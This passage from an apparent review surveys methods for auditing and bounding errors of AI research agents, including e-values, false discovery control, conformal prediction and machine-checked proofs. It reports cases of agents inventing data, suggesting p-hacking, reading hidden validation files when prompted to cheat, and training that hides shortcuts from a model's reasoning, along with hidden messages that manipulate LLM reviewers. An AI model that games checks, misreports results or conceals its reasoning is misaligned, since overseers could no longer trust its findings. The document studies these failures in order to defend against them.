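Xu and colleagues deleted the scores and renamed the options everywhere. Renaming changed 12.5% of the model's choices when the options had readable names, but essentially none when they had meaningless codes. The names therefore influenced the model when it had no results to go by. Renaming options may be a way to look for training-data bias in a research agent, although this test had only four options.

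A second test was closer to real research. GPT-6 Astra received the results of eight trials, ran three new experiments and then chose one of 96 configurations:

| Change to the eight trials | First experiment changed | Final choice changed | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.618 |
| Scores swapped | 71% | 88% | 0.359 |
| Complete records moved | 3% | 0% | 0.617 |
| Options renamed | −4% | −2% | 0.619 |

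(The correction for random variation can produce small negative numbers.) The agent's three new experiments did not undo the damage from the false scores. Random search with the same false record did better, at 0.443. The agent clearly used its record, but either it relied on the record too readily or three experiments were too few to reveal the problem.

Ordinary performance tests can miss differences between programs. Xu and colleagues trained five pairs of small programs that gave identical answers on the original records. When the researchers moved complete records, one program in each pair never changed its answers, while the other changed 54% to 80% of them.

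Like the score swaps in Chan and Mora Jimenez's experiment, the method shows whether an agent responds to its record, but not whether it responds well. Some swaps should change nothing, such as those between two poor options. The auditor must also be able to restart the agent from a saved point. The present tests cover only choices from fixed lists.

### How reliable is a model as judge?

Several of these methods depend on a language model's judgement, so the judge may share the agent's errors. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of false claims. If their misses were independent, only 4% of false claims would get past both. But if half of each judge's misses are claims that both models believe, at least 10% would get past both. Adding more judges with the same beliefs would not catch those claims.

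Models from different developers seem to share fairly few errors about simple facts. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. A different model is therefore a much better judge than a second copy of the agent. The overlap may be larger for scientific judgement, since models from different companies proposed similar hypotheses in Bisht and colleagues' test. For example, two models that both learned to predict good results from platinum could easily approve the same poor plan.

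Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by telling their judge to rely only on the evidence supplied. This helps with published facts, but a judge can still misread evidence it doesn't understand. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra repeated its integrity verdicts more reliably than Claude Opus 5.5, but this doesn't show that its verdicts were more accurate, because a judge with a fixed bias would also be consistent.

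A judge may also be deliberately manipulated. Luo and colleagues cite reports that human researchers have hidden messages in their papers to win good reviews from language models, often successfully. They did not test whether AI scientist systems do the same, but rewarding an agent for good reviews would give it an incentive to do so.

### When training hides the evidence

Auditors often search a model's written reasoning for signs of a shortcut, such as a plan to invent missing data. Training can make this search less useful. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its reasoning.

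An auditor who reads only the reasoning can't tell which of these has happened, so clean reasoning is weaker evidence of honest work if developers have trained the model to produce it.

The rest of the trace is less prone to this problem because the scaffold records the tool calls and their results. If the molybdenum nitride simulation crashed, the error message is in the log even if the model never mentions it. The scaffold has to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

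## How tightly can the errors be bounded?

Detecting errors doesn't guarantee a limit on them, because an auditor that finds most of the faults in one set of projects might find far fewer in another. A mathematical guarantee limits how often an error occurs, say to at most 5% of the time, if its assumptions hold, even if nobody ever learns which results were wrong. Such guarantees can cover false discoveries, wrong answers, wasted runs and false steps in a proof. They differ mainly in how easily an agent can break their assumptions.

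### Betting against the null hypothesis

Suppose the catalyst agent suspects that a trace of potassium raises palladium's yield. The null hypothesis is that potassium has no effect. A conventional test returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. When there is no effect, an agent that runs one planned test and reports an effect if p is at most 0.05 will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. But an agent can easily keep testing until a result passes that threshold. Across 20 independent tests with no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

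With e-values, the agent can stop at any time. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse. The agent can stake the whole payout on a new bet with new data, which multiplies the e-values. Values of 3, 2.5 and 3 turn one dollar into $22.50. For an error limit of α = 0.05, the agent may report an effect as soon as the product reaches 1/α = 20.

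This works because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets by choosing when to stop. If the null hypothesis is true, the agent's average final wealth is at most one dollar. Let *q* be the probability that it stops with at least 20 dollars. Those cases alone contribute at least 20*q* to the average, so 20*q* ≤ 1 and *q* ≤ 0.05.

A program can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula

*e* = κ*p*^(κ−1)

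for any κ between 0 and 1 that the experimenter fixes in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.5/√0.04 = 2.5. The freedom to stop early has a price, since a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20 by itself.

### An agent that designs its own tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that lets agents design the tests under this rule. One agent proposes a test of something the hypothesis implies. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data tables, but not the data. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, another agent writes the code and returns a p-value, and a program multiplies the e-values.

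In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the starting dollar. The second gave 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third returned no result, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The final product was 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. (The failed test evidently counted as a p-value of 1, because the product would otherwise be twice as large.)

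The guarantee needs three assumptions:

1. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test is true as well.
2. Each e-value still averages at most 1 given the data used so far, so the agent must choose a test before it sees that test's data.
3. The decision to stop depends only on data the agent has already used.

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on false hypotheses, which they created by shuffling the columns of real datasets. DiscoveryBench covers fields from sociology to engineering, and the other two sets concern genes that regulate immune proteins. The limit was 0.10 throughout:

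| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Same, without the relevance check | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Same, with Fisher's older way of combining p-values | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.23 | 0.78 | – |

The full system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error rate reached 0.78 even though the e-value formula was the same. The weaker model must therefore have produced irrelevant tests or invalid p-values, which a proof about e-values can't prevent.

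Even the good results may be somewhat optimistic. Shuffling removes most relationships from the data, including irrelevant ones that a badly chosen test would find in real data. Three of the researchers also rated 90 proposed tests by hand. They judged 77% to follow strongly from the main hypothesis, while the relevance checker passed 85%.

### From one hypothesis to many

POPPER limits the chance of confirming any one false hypothesis, but a reader usually wants to know what share of the reported findings is false. Suppose an agent tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and its tests have a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It will report about 6 true effects and 9 false ones, so about 60% of its discoveries are false. The false discovery rate is the average of this share over many repetitions.

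A rule called eBH controls the false discovery rate with e-values. It ranks the *K* hypotheses by e-value and reports the top *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which

*k* × (*k*th largest e-value) / *K* ≥ 1/α

With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, an e-value multiplied by its rank, counting from the largest, must reach 100. If the three largest e-values are 60, 55 and 40 and the others are below 5, the first three products are 60, 110 and 120. The third product passes, so the agent may report all three hypotheses. The rule works even if the tests depend on one another, as an agent's tests usually do.

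Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tried to limit false discoveries by agents that look for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. Agents that relied on their own judgement had false discovery rates of at least 0.4. Spending half the budget on fresh tests and applying eBH brought the rates close to the limit of 0.1, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. On some tasks the rate still exceeded the limit, perhaps because agents proposed hypotheses that were impossible to test properly.

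The eBH rule also requires setting a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high makes every test stricter. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, lets the number depend on the results. Its standard version keeps the guarantee by showing the agent that chooses the next hypothesis only the rough range of each e-value so far, not the underlying outputs. It found more true patterns than the comparable methods that also have guarantees.

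*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) uses an older method, LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each discovery restores some of it. In an illustrative sequence, the second test had a p-value of 0.048, but the budget allowed a threshold of only 0.0025, so the result didn't count as a discovery. Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true. Testing each at a threshold of 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41%, compared with 1.1% for LORD. But LORD found only 29% of the true effects, while testing at 0.05 found 64%. For an agent that can easily repeat its most promising experiments, missing so many true effects may be worse than making more false discoveries.

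### Invented data, invalid tests and unreported attempts

All these guarantees assume that the data are real observations. If the agent makes up the data, as in the silent substitutions described earlier, it can produce an e-value of any size.

Invalid tests also break the guarantee, even when all the data are real. In an example from *Fisher-R1* (2026), GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset, fitted an ordinary linear regression anyway, and reported a false effect. The paper also introduces 425 tasks that measure how well agents choose and carry out statistical tests. In Sargsyan's experiments, a common test for comparing machine-learning programs rejected true null hypotheses 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because it treated overlapping data as independent. In one case study of five ideas, this test gave three p-values below 0.0001, which passed even LORD's strict thresholds,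 while a valid test found no significant effect.

The agent can also run many analyses and report only the best result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company compare versions of its product. In several sessions, the agent suggested ways to make a result look significant, such as dropping data from unfavourable days. Analysts' time used to limit such searches, but an agent can make each extra comparison with almost no extra effort.

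Averaging e-values is a simple way to correct for selective reporting if every attempt is recorded. The average of ten e-values from the same data is a valid e-value because its expected value is still at most 1 under the null hypothesis, but the largest of the ten is not. If one analysis gives 30 and the other nine give 0.5 each, the average is 3.45, far short of the 20 needed to claim a discovery at α = 0.05. An agent that reported only the 30 would wrongly appear to meet that threshold.

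The scaffold has to keep the record of attempts, since an agent may leave some out. In Sargsyan's system, a test can't run without updating the error budget. Sargsyan also tested a separate sandbox, not yet used in the main system, that hides the validation data from the agent's code. When a prompt encouraged cheating, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's working programs read the validation file if it was available. None could read it inside the sandbox.

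Preregistration, a public commitment to one analysis before the data exist, is the usual protection against selective reporting. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that it fails for studies that use a language model as their instrument, because researchers can run a released model as often as they like before they commit to an analysis. As the title suggests, they could instead preregister before the model they will use exists.

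### When should an agent decline to answer?

Conformal prediction limits how often a prediction misses the truth, without assuming that the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the catalyst agent has 99 calibration examples, which are past simulations whose yields it predicted before each run. The agent calculates the absolute error of each prediction and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives the position of the cut-off for *n* examples and an error limit of α as (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. For a 10% limit this is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the agent uses the 90th smallest error.

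If that error is 6 percentage points, the agent can give each new prediction a margin of 6 points either way. A predicted yield of 52% becomes 46% to 58%, which is below platinum's 61%, so the agent can drop that option. A prediction of 57% becomes 51% to 63%, which includes platinum's 61%, so the agent should run the simulation before deciding.

The argument assumes only that the 100 cases, old and new, were equally likely to occur in any order, a property called exchangeability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

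The 10% limit applies to the average over all cases. If nine tenths of the predictions concern common metals and miss 6% of the time, those for rare materials could miss 46% of the time without breaking the limit. The limit may also be misleading if an agent declines some questions. An agent that answers 40 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% over all questions, but 25% of its answers are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore limits the error rate among the answers the model gives, which matters more to a user.

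### Agents that change their own data

A research agent violates exchangeability because it uses old results to choose new runs. If it tests the option with the highest predicted yield, it tends to pick one whose yield was overestimated. It may also calibrate its predictions on platinum and then move to molybdenum nitride, where they are less accurate. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes this problem for programs that design proteins. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues proved that conformal prediction can in principle be extended to any such process, but they call the most general version "exceedingly impractical to compute".

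Errors are harder to bound over long runs, because the error rate at each step doesn't determine how many runs will contain an error. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is 90% confident in each, and is right 90% of the time at each. If the errors are independent, it completes 35% of runs without an error. If all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs, it completes 90% without one. Its confidence at each step is equally accurate in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a similar counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their tests of four models over up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

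One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, start with any program that scores an agent's steps. At each step, they estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and they raise an alarm if this ratio passes a threshold. They set the threshold from the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached. This limits the chance of stopping a run that would have succeeded, however long the run is.

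To keep false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 successful runs to set the threshold (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, rounded up). The new runs must also come from the same kind of task as these runs. The limit applies only to false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. Users can reverse the test to limit missed failures instead. On one dataset, stopping doubtful runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the text it would otherwise have generated.

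Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal more directly with agents that change their own data. Their method starts from a safe policy, a way of choosing actions whose risk is known to be acceptable, and limits how far a new policy may depart from it:

new probability ∝ min(π_new, β × π_safe)

If the safe policy would test molybdenum nitride 5% of the time and the new one 40%, then β = 3 caps it at 15% before rescaling. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond, but it does know how it has changed its own probabilities. It can therefore reweight its old data to estimate the risk under each value of β, starting with the safest, and stop before the estimate exceeds the limit. The expected loss is then at most

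α + max(α, *B* − α) × ε

where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change if one data point were different. With α = 0.2, *B* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24.

In simulated sequence design, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals eventually broke the design rules and were useless. Moderate limits on that risk slightly improved the final designs because the agent wasted fewer tests, but the limits that helped were loose, at above 60%. The researchers also had to approximate the weights in the proof, and the method requires action probabilities that users of a closed commercial model may not be able to get.

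Other methods need frequent feedback. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses e-values to decide when an agent may release an answer, but a verifier must check the answer in every round, even if the agent withholds it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) requires only a thumbs up or down on released answers and allows conditions to change. Its bound on the total excess error grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the bound on the average excess halves when the number of rounds quadruples. This makes the bound useful for a chatbot with millions of users, but of little use in a search of 20 runs.

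### Limiting wasted runs

A laboratory can limit the cost of bad planning without knowing anything about the model. It gives every second run to the agent and the others to an independent baseline, such as Bayesian optimisation, which sees only its own results. After 2*T* runs, the baseline has made exactly the *T* choices it would have made alone. If *A* is the agent's best result and *B* the baseline's, the best overall is

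max(*A*, *B*) ≥ *B*

so the combined search after 2*T* runs is at least as good as the baseline after *T*. If the agent spends its ten runs on platinum, the baseline still has ten of its own.

This bound holds whether the agent hallucinates, stays near its first success or prefers famous materials. The combined search can still do worse than a baseline that has all 20 runs. If Bayesian optimisation alone would need 12 runs to find the best catalyst, the combined search might need 24. A laboratory that trusts its agent more can give the baseline a quarter of the runs, but then 20 runs guarantee only what the baseline would find in five.

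The baseline must not use the agent's results, which would often help it but could also lead it away from an option it would have found alone. The results must also be genuine, since an invented yield of 95% would beat any real one. If measurements are noisy, the highest reading may be high by chance, so the laboratory needs to repeat some measurements before choosing the best option.

### Letting a statistical method choose

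Hybrid systems divide the work differently, with the language model supplying prior knowledge and another program choosing the experiments. In LLMNN, which Gupta and colleagues proposed after their shuffling test, the model names five promising genes in each round. The program then fills the batch of 128 with the most similar untested genes, using measurements of how cells depend on each gene. A memory of earlier choices prevents repeats. The table shows the average number of hits, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model:

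| Dataset | LLMNN | Same, with random starting genes | Model picks the whole batch | Linear UCB | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 179.4 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 110 | 139 |
| IFNG | 95.2 | 53.6 | 83.6 | 98 | 24 |
| Carnevale | 68.2 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 51 | 20.4 |
| Sanchez | 63.6 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 75 | 24.6 |
| Sanchez Down | 47.2 | 29.4 | 60.0 | 87 | 33 |

The model's suggestions helped, since random starting genes gave fewer hits on every dataset. But linear UCB, a purely statistical method, did better on three of the five. It also found more of the molecules with high ionisation energies, 283 against 173. Choosing near neighbours takes no account of uncertainty and works poorly when similar candidates behave differently. Gupta and colleagues suggest using a Gaussian process to decide how many tests each suggestion deserves.

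*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) has the model propose competing hypotheses and uses a scoring rule to pick the experiment that should best tell them apart. It recovered more of the correct equations and structures than earlier methods, with fewer experiments. But all the experiments were simulations, and the system can't test an explanation that the model never proposes.

Giving the agent a statistical tool is not enough. In tests by Akke and colleagues, agents that could consult the best statistical methods before making the final choice still didn't reliably beat those methods. The researchers recommend keeping prior knowledge and data separate because of context-stickiness. The best hybrid result so far may be from Edwards and colleagues, whose system hands over from Gemini 3.1 Pro to a trained program. None of these hybrids has a guarantee against a bad prior, but a laboratory can add a guarantee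 by alternating the hybrid's runs with those of an independent baseline.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a checker can make a model's false steps harmless. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Sargsyan's Lean proofs about LORD, for example, take up about 1,450 lines and rely on no unproved steps.

Readers can trust the result without following every line of such a proof. If a language model writes one and invents a lemma or skips a case, the checker rejects that step and the model has to try again. Hallucinations waste time and computing power, but they can't make a false theorem pass unless the checker has a fault. Using independent checkers reduces that risk.

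A machine-checked proof "guarantees only that the *stated* theorem holds", as Sargsyan notes, so people still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted. The proofs about LORD establish that the method stays within its error budget when calculated with exact real numbers. But computers round, and in one example rounding pushed a threshold above the available budget by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Sargsyan had to prove separately that this can't happen with the settings used. The proofs also assume valid p-values, and no proof about LORD can show that an agent chose the right test.

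Simulations have the same gap, and it is often much wider. A checker could prove that the catalyst program solves its equations correctly, and simple rules could reject a yield above 100% or mismatched units. But the program would solve the equations equally well with an activation energy of 90 kilojoules per mole instead of 80. The correct value is a property of molybdenum nitride, so checking the code can't establish it.

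*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) contrasts agents that write software with agents that analyse data. A software agent can run its program to see whether it works, but a data-analysis agent can't check its conclusions against the biological process behind its data without a new experiment. The paper therefore recommends using agents to try to refute hypotheses rather than to produce more positive findings. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that even a new experiment can mislead, because a changed signal may come from the sample, a drifting instrument or the measurement itself. They ask for a verified sample, a qualified measurement and independent confirmation before anyone accepts a physical claim.

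A laboratory could estimate the activation energy by measuring the reaction rate at 600 and 700 kelvin, away from the conditions that destroy the product. The rate should rise about 9.9-fold if the energy is 80 kilojoules per mole and 13.2-fold if it is 90. Measuring each rate to within 5% would be enough to tell these values apart.
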